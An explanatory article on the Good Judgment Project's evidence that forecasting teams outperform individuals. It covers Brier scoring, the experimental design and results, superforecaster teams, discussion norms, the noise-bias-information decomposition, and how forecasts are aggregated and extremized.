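# Deliberating teams in forecasting: the Good Judgment Project evidence and the groups that forecast AI

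## The Good Judgment Project's test of teams against individuals

A deliberating team is a group of forecasters who share evidence and criticise one another's reasoning before each gives a probability for a future event. Psychologists disagree about whether this discussion helps. It lets forecasters learn what the others know, but it can also spread mistakes among them. People who work alone make different mistakes, and averaging their forecasts cancels many of these, but averaging does not remove a mistake that the forecasters share.

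The Good Judgment Project, an academic group, ran one of the largest experiments on this question while competing in a forecasting tournament that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. It assigned volunteers at random to forecast alone or in teams, and the team members were more accurate. The support this result gives to other groups depends on what the experiment compared, including for groups such as Samotsvety that forecast the arrival and risks of advanced AI.

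The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sponsored a competition among five research groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and sent daily forecasts to an independent evaluator, on about 100 questions a year, according to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. The Good Judgment Project's papers describe all five groups as university-based, but IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory and Jacobs Strategic Solutions as prime contractors alongside George Mason University and the University of California, Berkeley. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the project from the University of Pennsylvania, with colleagues at Berkeley.

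IARPA hoped that the groups would beat the plain average of a crowd by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. Tetlock recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015) that the Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in its first year. That result reflected everything the project tried, so it could not on its own show that teams help. The project tested teams separately in an experiment among its own forecasters. Mellers, one of the project's leaders, said in *How can we improve the science of forecasting?* (2015) that she had expected the independent forecasters to win because their errors would average out.

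### Scoring a forecast

The tournament used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability forecast for each possible outcome of a question and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event, and so 10% on its not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

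This rule gives people a reason to report their true beliefs. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q has an expected score of 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

It also favours people who reach the right answer early, because a forecast counts for every day it stands. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) describes a forecaster who gives 60% for the first 15 days of a question and 85% for the next 15, after which the event happens. The forecasts score 0.32 a day in the first half and 0.045 in the second, for an average of 0.1825. Spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes would have scored 0.53 on the questions of the first two years. The 743 forecasters studied in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) averaged 0.30.

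A good Brier score depends on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration but no resolution, and scores 0.42. Another says 10% for 60 of the events, of which 6 happen, and 60% for the other 40, of which 24 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.30 by separating the more likely events from the less likely ones.

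Formally, group the forecasts by stated probability. Let f be the probability stated in a group, o the share of that group's events that happened, and b the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

where the averages run over all forecasts. The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third measures how hard the questions are, which no forecaster controls. On the 0-to-2 scale every term doubles.

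### The design

Year 1 ran from September 2011 to April 2012. Mellers and colleagues crossed three kinds of training with four ways of working, which made twelve conditions. Some people got no training. Others got about 45 minutes of scenario training, on imagining more possible futures and keeping their probabilities coherent, or of probability training, on using comparison classes, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. The four ways of working were these:

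- Independent forecasters worked alone.
- Crowd-belief forecasters also worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts.
- Team forecasters belonged to groups of up to 25 and discussed the questions on a website.
- The rest traded in a prediction market, which Mellers and colleagues leave out of their comparison.

The crowd-belief condition was a compromise that gave people the crowd's numbers, which might be informative, but not the arguments behind them. The risk was that people would copy the most common answer.

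Excluding the market traders, 1,593 people started Year 1, about 177 in each of nine conditions, and only 7% dropped out. They were an unusual group, all with at least a bachelor's degree and nearly two thirds with some postgraduate training. Men made up 83% of them, and everyone had taken about two hours of tests to get in. They earned $150 for the season regardless of how well they forecast. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not have picked ones that suited teams. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked.

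In Year 2, from June 2012 to April 2013, the project kept what had worked, dropped scenario training and the crowd-belief condition, and capped teams at 15 members. Returning forecasters stayed in their old condition if it still existed, and the project reassigned the rest at random. It also named the 60 best performers of Year 1 (five from each condition, about the top 2%) superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of 12.

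### The result

In Year 1, team forecasters beat crowd-belief forecasters, who in turn beat independent ones. The t statistics, which express a difference as a multiple of its standard error, were 5.52 and 5.92 respectively. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. In Year 2, teams again beat independent forecasters (F(1, 882) = 62.76, p < .001). There was also an interaction with training, in which people with neither training nor a team did much worse than everyone else.

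Mellers and colleagues then split the forecasts by when people made them, using questions that stayed open for at least a month. These are the average Brier scores for Year 2:

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Independent, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
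| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among people with probability training, teams had almost no advantage in the first week, scoring 0.40 against 0.42 for independents. The gap was 0.08 in both the middle two weeks of a question's run and the last week. Untrained teams led by 0.08 from the start. In Year 1, however, the first-week lead was larger for trained teams (0.05) than for untrained ones (0.02), so the early advantage looks real but small and unsteady. The late advantage is much more consistent. In the last week, team members scored between 0.05 and 0.10 better than independents with the same training, in both years and under every kind of training. One plausible explanation is that teams help largely by passing on news. A forecaster who misses a decisive report in a question's final days scores much worse, and a teammate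 who posts the article prevents that. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

Most of the teams' gain seems to have been in resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from events that will not. Group condition had a strong effect on resolution in both years (F = 78.53 and 60.92). Mellers and colleagues report an effect of teams on calibration only in Year 2, and it was far weaker (F = 7.07). One would expect this pattern if team members had more information.

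The superforecasters' row is not part of the randomised comparison, because the project picked these people for their accuracy. Determining whether working in teams added anything to their individual skill requires other evidence.

### What the comparison measures, and what it bundles

All these scores are for individual members. No team had to agree on a number, and a member who thought the others were wrong could enter a different probability. The case for independence, however, is that errors cancel when many forecasts are averaged. A team could make every member more accurate and still make the average less accurate, if it made their errors more alike. Members' scores alone therefore cannot refute that case. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, pooled the Year 1 forecasts within each condition and found that the teams' aggregate also beat those of the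 independent and crowd-belief forecasters. On these questions, at least, the benefit of sharing outweighed the loss of independence.

Joining a team changed several things at once. Team members, unlike independent forecasters, received instruction in holding each other to high standards of evidence, explaining their forecasts and criticising constructively. Teams had a collective score and could see how they ranked against other teams. (Mellers and colleagues define that score as the median of the members' scores, to encourage harmony; Horowitz and colleagues describe it as the average.) Members could also look up each team-mate's accuracy on every closed question, and so learn whom to listen to. They worked online, at different times of day, mostly under usernames and without an appointed leader. Ungar and colleagues point out that they ran no face-to-face version. The experiment is therefore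 evidence for the combination of discussion, instruction, team rivalry and a particular kind of website, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed. A group that copies only the discussion may not get the whole benefit.

The crowd-belief condition isolates the effect of seeing other people's forecasts. Its members saw those numbers without any reasons, and that alone made them forecast better than independents. Teams had no systematic display of their members' forecasts, although members could mention theirs in discussion, so their further lead over crowd-belief forecasters must come mostly from something other than seeing the numbers.

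Forecasters also chose which questions to answer. They had to answer 25 a season to get paid, and averaged 48 in Year 1 and 65 in Year 2. Team members answered fewer than people working alone. Forecasters can lower their Brier scores by choosing easy questions, so Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question, giving forecasters credit only for doing better than others on the same question.

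The standardisation accounts for questions that are easy for everybody, but it does less to account for questions that are easy for the person who picks them, and the rules encouraged such picking. Mellers and colleagues explain in the 2015 paper that anyone who skipped a question received the average score of their condition, so it made sense to answer only when one knew more than the average forecaster. The researchers left these filled-in scores out of their analysis, but the incentive had already affected which questions people answered. If team members were choosier, some of their lead came from the questions they chose. The standardisation cannot rule this out, though the difference in the number of questions answered was modest.

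Two other possible explanations for the team effect are that teams prompted people to forecast later, when more was known, or to update more often. Team members did update slightly more, making 1.5 forecasts per question against 1.3 in Year 1, and 1.6 against 1.4 in Year 2. Superforecasters made 7.8. Mellers and colleagues added the date of the first forecast and the number of forecasts per question to a regression, and the team effect remained clearly significant, with t statistics of −10.99 and −7.03 (negative values mean lower, better scores). Controlling for the number of forecasts may even understate the effect, since teams may help partly by getting people to update more often.

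These controls do not address one weakness in the published tests. The tests base their degrees of freedom on the number of people, but people in the same team read the same articles and are not independent observations. If a tenth of the variation in accuracy lay between teams of 25, the t statistic for teams against crowd-belief forecasters would drop from 5.5 to a little under 4. That would still be convincing, especially with a second year's result in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest.

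### Where the percentages come from

Most people encounter this finding as a percentage, and the percentages vary widely. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) collected the percentages in *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, and inferred that "X% better" means a Brier score X% lower.

The largest figures are 60% for Year 1 and 78% for Year 2. They are the margins by which the project's official forecasts beat the control group, and they do not isolate the effect of teams because training, talent and statistics also contributed. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, likewise report the 60% as the margin by which the project's best algorithms beat the simple average of untrained people working alone. The government case study's figure of about 70% over the benchmark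 does not isolate the effect of teams either.

According to the book, teams were 23% more accurate than individuals and beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%. The two figures are compatible because averaging a crowd's forecasts removes a good part of the individual error, which makes the average much more accurate than a typical member. The 23% is also roughly consistent with the 2014 paper. A crude average over the paper's three time periods puts team members' Brier scores between 15% and 23% below those of independents with the same training, depending on the year and the training.

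Tetlock and colleagues also report a boost of "roughly 10%" over working alone, but for teams and prediction markets together. Market traders have no individual Brier scores, so this figure presumably comes from comparing pooled forecasts. That would explain why it matches the book's smaller number.

The effect looks smaller still on other measures. In the 2015 paper, being in a team correlated with standardised Brier scores at −0.30, against −0.17 for probability training. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy between people. Horowitz and colleagues, using data from Years 2 and 3, found that ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals, while elite teams did far better than both. The 60% and 78% figures would mislead someone deciding whether to put forecasters in a team. A fair summary is that teams improve the typical member's score by perhaps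 a fifth and the pooled forecast by about a tenth.

### A question the teams lost

Averages like these can include bad misses. On 1 September 2011 the tournament asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without an incident. This was sound because, if such incidents occur at a steady rate, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 4% with twenty days left. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass.

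Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, and untrained independent forecasters averaged 1.31. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned the same scores. Nobody had evidence of the stabbing to share beforehand, and forecasters who had sensibly given lower probabilities by December scored worse.

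## What members of accurate teams did, and the norms drawn from it

Nobody could have foreseen the stabbing, but groups also make mistakes that come from the discussion itself. Mellers and colleagues listed several of these dangers before they reported that their own teams had done well:

- Groupthink is a state in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea from case studies of foreign policy failures.
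- An information cascade happens when people give their judgements one after another, and each follows the earlier judgements instead of their own evidence.
- Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort when other people share the work.
- Groups also tend to talk about what every member already knows and to neglect facts that only one member has.

A cascade can mislead people who all reason sensibly. Suppose each member of a large group has a private clue to a yes-or-no question, and each clue points the right way two times in three. The members announce their answers in turn. If the first two say yes, the third should also say yes, even if their own clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the group never learns their clues. If people whose evidence is evenly balanced go with their own clue, the group settles on the wrong answer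 about one time in five, however large it is. A majority vote of 100 people who had not heard each other's answers would almost never be wrong.

Announcing probabilities makes this less likely. Starting from even odds, the third person would say 67% after seeing a contrary clue and 89% after seeing a supporting one, so the others could tell which clue that person had seen.

Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, which found that groups were more prone to bias than individuals in most experiments, but less prone in some. But experiments on groupthink have usually brought strangers together for a single task, with no chance to learn from their mistakes.

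### Safeguards in the project's teams

Several features of the Good Judgment Project's teams should have made these problems less likely. Members went by usernames and had no appointed leader, so rank had less influence on whose view won. They also wrote at different times, which probably reduced the pressure to conform. Members who disagreed could enter their own forecasts and wait to see who was right.

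However, those forecasts were not private, and the published design did not require members to forecast before reading what their team-mates had written. An early, confident forecast could therefore still influence everyone else.

Visible scores tied status to accuracy, and the rankings between teams gave members a reason to work. Horowitz and colleagues saw a risk that rankings within a team would lead members to leave the work to those with the best reputations. They based their case for these safeguards on earlier research and did not compare the project's teams with teams that had leaders or used real names.

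Tetlock told the Edge class that groupthink was not much of a threat in virtual teams without leaders, and that getting enough coordination was the harder problem. But some teams had taboos, and usernames do little to help when all the members of a team dislike the same answer. One question was whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters took this to mean "did Israel kill Arafat?", saw the question as an attack on Israel and answered no. Tetlock said that this kind of reaction quickly shuts down conversation in a group. The best superforecasters considered the other ways polonium could have got there, and gave higher probabilities. The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

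### Forecasters just above and just below the cutoff

The elite teams far outscored everyone else, but their members might have done equally well anywhere. Horowitz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the team from its members' talent with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of a cutoff. To be invited to an elite team for Year 2, forecasters had to answer at least 45 questions in Year 1 and score in the top 2% of their experimental condition. Forecasters just above and just below the cutoff had very similar scores, and so almost the same skill. If the two groups performed differently the next year, the invitation was probably the reason.

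They fitted this equation:

Year 2 accuracy = a + b × (distance of Year 1 score from the cutoff) + β × (1 if invited, 0 if not) + error

Here b captures the tendency of better forecasters to stay better, and β is the jump at the cutoff. The estimate of β was 0.265 standard deviations of forecasters' scores on the same question, with a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.33. The estimate barely changed when Horowitz and colleagues added other measures of Year 1 accuracy and participation. It also held up when they let b differ on the two sides of the cutoff.

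Some people declined their invitations. Horowitz and colleagues still counted them as invited, because those who accepted may have been more motivated. The estimate is therefore probably smaller than the effect of joining a team.

They also kept only people who answered at least 30 questions in Year 2, and this too may understate the effect. Superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions that year, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, according to Mellers and colleagues. So the filter probably removed more half-hearted forecasters from the uninvited group, which would make that group look better than it was.

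A more serious weakness is that the project had only 60 elite places in Year 2, so few forecasters were close to the cutoff. The fitted line therefore depends on forecasters much further away, and if the true relationship is curved, the estimated jump could partly reflect that curve.

It is also unclear from the design which part of the invitation helped. Invited forecasters got discussion, better team-mates, the title of superforecaster, and training if they had not already had it. Training alone cannot explain the elite teams' lead, because ordinary teams with the same training did worse, but the other influences are hard to separate. Some of the people who missed the cutoff worked alone, but others were already in ordinary teams, so an invitation would have given them a better team rather than their first one. The result is better evidence that very good forecasters do better when they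 work with each other than it is for the broader claim that groups beat individuals. Horowitz and colleagues call it especially strong evidence for the broader claim.

Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in the project's main paper on these forecasters, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters as a group kept their accuracy two years in a row. People picked for one exceptional year usually do worse the next, because some of their success was luck. The paper attributes the superforecasters' success to ability and thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a richer working environment, and concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created". About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo.

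### How the teams talked

Forecasters could explain each forecast in writing. Team-mates could read these explanations, but only the researchers could read those of forecasters who worked alone. Horowitz and colleagues compared teams using the explanations from Years 2 and 3. All the findings that follow are correlations.

Members of elite teams wrote more and longer explanations per question than anyone else. Trained teams also wrote more per question than untrained teams, which wrote about as little as people working alone. Elite and trained teams were more likely to keep writing after a first explanation.

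In elite teams, the busiest member typically posted three to six times as many explanations as the average member. In other teams, the busiest member posted at least eight times the average on about half of the questions. In a team of 15, eight times the average is more than half of everything the team wrote. Horowitz and colleagues interpret this as one person dominating the conversation, but a high ratio could also mean that the team posted very little. If only two members of a team of 15 post, with one explanation each, the busiest member already has 7.5 times the average. Elite teams were also slightly smaller, which limits how high the ratio can go.

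Teams were more accurate when a larger share of their members commented on a typical question. After adjusting for the type of team, Horowitz and colleagues found that the gain levelled off when about 40% of members commented, mostly because only elite teams went beyond that. Without the adjustment, it continued until about half of the members commented. Mellers and colleagues found that individuals who commented more also had better (lower) Brier scores, with correlations of −0.19 in Year 1 and −0.22 in Year 2, which account for about 4% to 5% of the variation between members. They attribute the teams' accuracy to members who gathered and shared information, but a correlation cannot establish this. Keen forecasters probably comment more and also research their own forecasts more carefully.

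Horowitz and colleagues studied the content of the comments with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They set it to find 45 topics in the first explanation each team member wrote on a question. One topic was teamwork, with people thanking team-mates or saying they were following someone's lead. Two others involved analysis. In one example, a forecaster used a random-walk model to estimate a 14% chance that a price would reach 105, noted that option prices implied about 10%, and asked team-mates to criticise the calculation.

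Mentioning team-mates had no clear relationship with accuracy on its own. In elite teams, however, explanations that combined teamwork with analysis were associated with better forecasts. The interaction was 2.86 (standard error 1.15, significant at the 5% level) for the topic about sharing information and 2.21 (standard error 1.18, significant only at the 10% level) for the topic about probabilities. Ordinary teams showed no such relationship. Horowitz and colleagues had to choose which topics to examine after the model had produced them, which makes chance findings more likely. The result is therefore weak evidence for the sensible idea that it helps to check a team-mate's reasoning and not just copy the answer.

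### The norms of superforecaster teams

Much of the advice now given to forecasting groups comes from what the project taught its teams and what its best forecasters reported doing. Tetlock says the project taught two discussion techniques. One was precision questioning, asking people to pin down vague claims and the evidence for them. The other was "constructive confrontation", a phrase from Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, for disagreeing without being disagreeable. Tetlock thought the superforecaster teams were particularly good at constructive confrontation.

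Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* also recommends a culture in which everyone, including subordinates, feels free to dissent. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that superforecaster forums commonly appoint a "red team" to look for arguments against the apparent consensus. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the training, which encouraged teams to seek out dissenting views.

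Elite teams also shared their sources. Their members were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask team-mates questions, according to *Superforecasters*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the project's research.

Another common recommendation is to review forecasts once the answers are known, which the scores on the project's website made easy. The book advises forecasters to look for the errors behind their mistakes while remembering that outcomes seem more predictable in hindsight. In Kokotajlo's summary, this is advice for individuals, and it is not evidence that reviewing forecasts together made teams more accurate.

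The randomised experiment tested teamwork as a package and did not separately test precision questioning, constructive confrontation, red teams, shared sources or reviews. Kokotajlo found it hard to tell how much of Tetlock's advice came from data and how much from interviews with superforecasters.

Some individual habits correlated with accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. The project also asked trained forecasters which principles from their training they had used in each explanation. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with better forecasts, according to Kokotajlo.

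### Estimating before and after discussion

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) turns several of these norms into a fixed procedure. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, describe how it works:

1. Each person researches the question alone and gives an anonymous probability, with reasons. They give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.
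2. Everyone sees a plot of the group's estimates and reads the reasons behind them.
3. The group discusses its differences and considers why the event might or might not happen.
4. Each person gives a second anonymous estimate.
5. A formula combines the second estimates, so the group does not have to agree.

The first step, in which people forecast before they see anyone else's number, addresses a weakness in the project's teams. It puts each person's own evidence on record and prevents anyone from starting a cascade by speaking first. Sharing written reasons also makes the group more likely to discuss facts that only one member knows. A drawback of anonymity is that members cannot give more weight to someone with a good track record.

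Researchers can also compare the two estimates to measure whether discussion moved people closer to the truth. Hanea and colleagues consider the second estimate better because people have reconsidered the evidence and heard challenges to their views. But their study is mainly about which formula combines the estimates best, so it doesn't test how much discussion improves them. The Good Judgment Project's experiment also didn't test this sequence of estimating, discussing and estimating again.

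### Less noise, less bias or more information

A team can improve its members' forecasts in different ways. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, used a statistical model called BIN to estimate how much each way contributed.

They explain bias, information and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows only that the coin is fair should say 25%. One who knows the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation is information because it tracks the outcome. Another forecaster, who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one, also says 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise. A third thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time and so always says 36% instead of 25%, which is bias.

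In the full model, an event happens if an unseen variable Z* is above zero. Z* has a normal distribution with mean μ* and variance 1. A forecaster interprets the evidence as another normal variable, Z, with mean μ* + μ and variance γ + δ, and the covariance of Z with Z* is γ. The bias is μ, the information is γ (from 0 for none to 1 for perfect foresight), and the noise is δ. The forecast is

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

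where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

Satopää and colleagues applied this to the project's yes-or-no questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each question was resolved. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Most groups overestimated the chance of change. Among trained forecasters, working in a team reduced bias from 0.42 to 0.31 and noise from 0.77 to 0.54, and raised information from 0.31 to 0.45.

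These changes affect each other, so the researchers introduced them one at a time in every possible order and averaged the results. The table gives the reduction in expected Brier score from each component, as a percentage of the first group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: individuals to teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals to teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
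| Trained ordinary teams to elite teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction made up nearly 60% of the modelled gain from teamwork for untrained forecasters and about 45% for trained ones. Bias reduction was the second-largest part of the gain, and increased information was the third. Teamwork was the only intervention that clearly reduced bias. Probability training, which the project had designed to correct biases, worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

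These results complicate the explanation that teams do better because their members know more. The improvement in resolution could also come from less noise, because noise mixes likely and unlikely events at the same stated probability. Information mattered more as a question's end approached, which fits the idea that team-mates pass on late news, while bias reduction mattered more earlier. Noise reduction still accounted for almost half of the trained teams' advantage throughout the last 60 days.

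Satopää and colleagues suggest that team members make fewer erratic forecasts because a bad one lowers their standing with their team-mates. They think bias may have fallen because members were told to question each other. No one has directly tested either explanation. The model could also be classifying some systematic errors as noise, although it recovered the right values from simulated data reasonably well.

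The source of the gain matters to anyone who plans to average the forecasts, because averaging removes much of the noise anyway. This may be partly why teams' advantage is smaller for pooled forecasts than for individual ones.

Competition for status may also have biased forecasts. About ten days before questions closed, elite teams briefly became more biased than ordinary trained teams, because the probabilities they gave to change fell too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters were trying to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score if it does not happen, which is 95% of the time. This makes their Brier score worse on average, but a forecaster who cares most about topping the rankings may think the risk worth taking.

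## Combining forecasts from people who have talked to each other

People who consult a forecasting group usually want a single number that combines its members' forecasts. Whether discussion improves that number depends on how similar it makes the members' errors.

### Better members can give a worse average

Take a forecaster's error to be the gap between the probability they give and the one that someone with all the available evidence would give. Suppose that n forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average zero, and that each has error variance v. Let r be the error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong in the same direction on the same questions. The variance of their average is then

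v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

This comes from adding n variances of v to n(n − 1) covariances of rv and dividing by n². It equals rv + (1 − r)v/n. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term, because the first is error that everyone shares.

Some illustrative numbers show how this can hurt a team. The average of twelve independent forecasters with v = 1 and r = 0.1 has a variance of 0.175. Twelve team-mates who have learned a lot from each other, but also picked up each other's mistakes, might have v = 0.6 and r = 0.5. Each team-mate is more accurate than any of the independent forecasters, yet the team's average has a variance of 0.325, nearly twice as high. Adding more members like them could never bring it below 0.3. With v still at 0.6, the team's average would be more accurate only if the correlation between its members' errors were below about 0.23.

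The formula leaves out shared bias, which averaging cannot remove. If discussion makes all the members less inclined to overestimate the chance of change, the aggregate's bias falls as much as theirs does. So the formula shows that teams could make an aggregate worse, but we need data to find out whether they do.

### How the project combined its forecasts

The Good Judgment Project's teams remained more accurate than its independent forecasters after aggregation. One reason may be that a pooled team forecast drew on several groups that worked separately. Each Year 1 condition had enough people for at least seven teams.

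The details of the algorithm changed from year to year, but it had four main steps:

1. Discount or discard old forecasts.
2. Give more weight to people who are likely to be accurate.
3. Average the forecasts.
4. Extremize the result, which means moving it away from 50%.

In Year 1, Ungar and colleagues reduced the weight of each forecast exponentially as it aged, with a time constant of a couple of days. With a two-day constant, a two-day-old forecast counts 37% as much as a new one, and a week-old forecast counts 3%. They also weighted people using tests of intelligence, personality and political knowledge, but this helped less than the other adjustments, of which extremizing helped most.

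By the fourth year the project could use people's track records to weight their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most accurate person in the ordinary teams got about 16 times the weight of the median one. The aggregation algorithm used only the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams, but the most recent 73% from elite teams. Elite forecasters updated far more often, which probably left fewer of their forecasts out of date.

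Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, measured the gain from each step on 113 questions. A simple average had a Brier score of 0.283. Keeping only recent forecasts lowered it to 0.249, weighting people by past accuracy to 0.217, and extremizing to 0.210. The forecasters were traders in a prediction market who also stated their beliefs, so the figures may not apply to teams. Extremizing may have added much less here than in Year 1 because it came last, after good weights had already given the best-informed people more influence.

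### When extremizing makes sense

The project extremized an average p with the formula

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a = 1 leaves the average alone and larger values push it further from 50%. The formula raises the odds to the power a. An average of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, and with a = 3 these become 343 to 27, or about 93%.

Moving the average forecast further from 50% can be exactly right. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds an independent clue that justifies 70%. Someone who had all three clues would multiply the odds together and get 93%. Each person was right to say 70% on their own evidence, but averaging their forecasts still gives 70%, which counts three clues as one. If all three had read the same article, there would be only one clue, and 70% would be right.

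The mistake can make a forecast score worse than saying 50% every time. If the true chance is 70%, the expected Brier score is 0.42 for a forecast of 70%, 0.50 for a forecast of 50%, and 0.52 for a forecast of 93%.

How far to extremize depends on whether people agree because they found different evidence that points the same way or because they shared evidence. Ungar and colleagues suggest that an aggregate may need no extremizing when all the forecasts are the same, but the three people with separate clues also gave the same forecast. After a team discussion, it is hard to tell from the forecasts why people agree.

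Noise is another reason to extremize. When the right answer is 90%, errors can lower a forecast by up to 90 points but raise it by only 10, so the average ends up too close to 50%. Dana and colleagues credit a 2014 paper by Jonathan Baron and colleagues with both this explanation and the other one, that individuals do not take account of the evidence other people hold. Talking deals with the second problem directly, because team-mates can include each other's evidence in their own forecasts.

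Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, formalize the argument about evidence by treating each forecast as the correct probability given one person's share of the information. The variance of a person's forecasts measures how much they know, and the covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much their knowledge overlaps. Under these assumptions, no weighted average is optimal, and the right correction depends on the overlap. A team that shares all its information has a large overlap, so its forecasts need little extremizing.

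The values that the project's researchers used are consistent with this:

| Forecasts | Value of a | An average of 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (Ungar and colleagues) | 3 to 4 | 93% to 97% |
| Year 3, market traders' stated beliefs (Dana and colleagues) | 2 | 84% |
| Year 4, ordinary teams (Atanasov and colleagues) | 1.5 | 78% |
| Year 4, elite teams (Atanasov and colleagues) | 1.32 | 75% |

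The rows come from different years and different versions of the algorithm, so the fall from 3 or 4 to 1.5 doesn't measure the effect of teamwork. The last two rows are easier to compare. Elite teams shared more evidence, and each member probably knew more to begin with, so their average needed a smaller adjustment toward 0% or 100%.

The formula also uses 50% as the starting point for every event. Suppose a type of event happens 20% of the time, and three people each have an independent clue that raises their forecast to 40%. Together the clues justify a forecast of about 83%. With a = 3, the formula would instead move the average of 40% down to 23%, because 40% is below 50%. Extremizing can therefore lower the forecast for a rare event when good evidence should raise it.

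The choice of average seems to matter less. Ungar and colleagues found that the median, without extremizing, was a close second to their best method. Atanasov and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of odds, which averages forecasts as log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. With the same weighting and extremizing, it scored 0.157 for elite teams, compared with 0.156 for the ordinary mean.

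### Teams against prediction markets

Prediction markets are a tougher benchmark than a simple average of independent forecasters. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $100 and trades at $30 implies a probability of about 30%. Traders move the price by acting on what they know, without having to explain their reasons.

In Year 1 the unweighted average of the teams' forecasts was less accurate than the market price. The teams beat the market only after Ungar and colleagues weighted the forecasts, discounted old ones and extremized the average.

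*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov, Tetlock, Mellers and others, reports a larger test with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned people to trade in a market, forecast alone or forecast in teams of up to 15, and left out superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. As in Year 1, market prices beat the simple average of people's forecasts in both seasons, but team forecasts beat the market once the algorithm had combined them. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov said the combined team forecasts had 10% to 20% less error than the market. Their advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

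The two methods compared here differed in more than one way. According to *Research Summary: Prediction Polling*, none of the traders worked in teams, and they used play money. A market of people who discussed the questions first might have done better.

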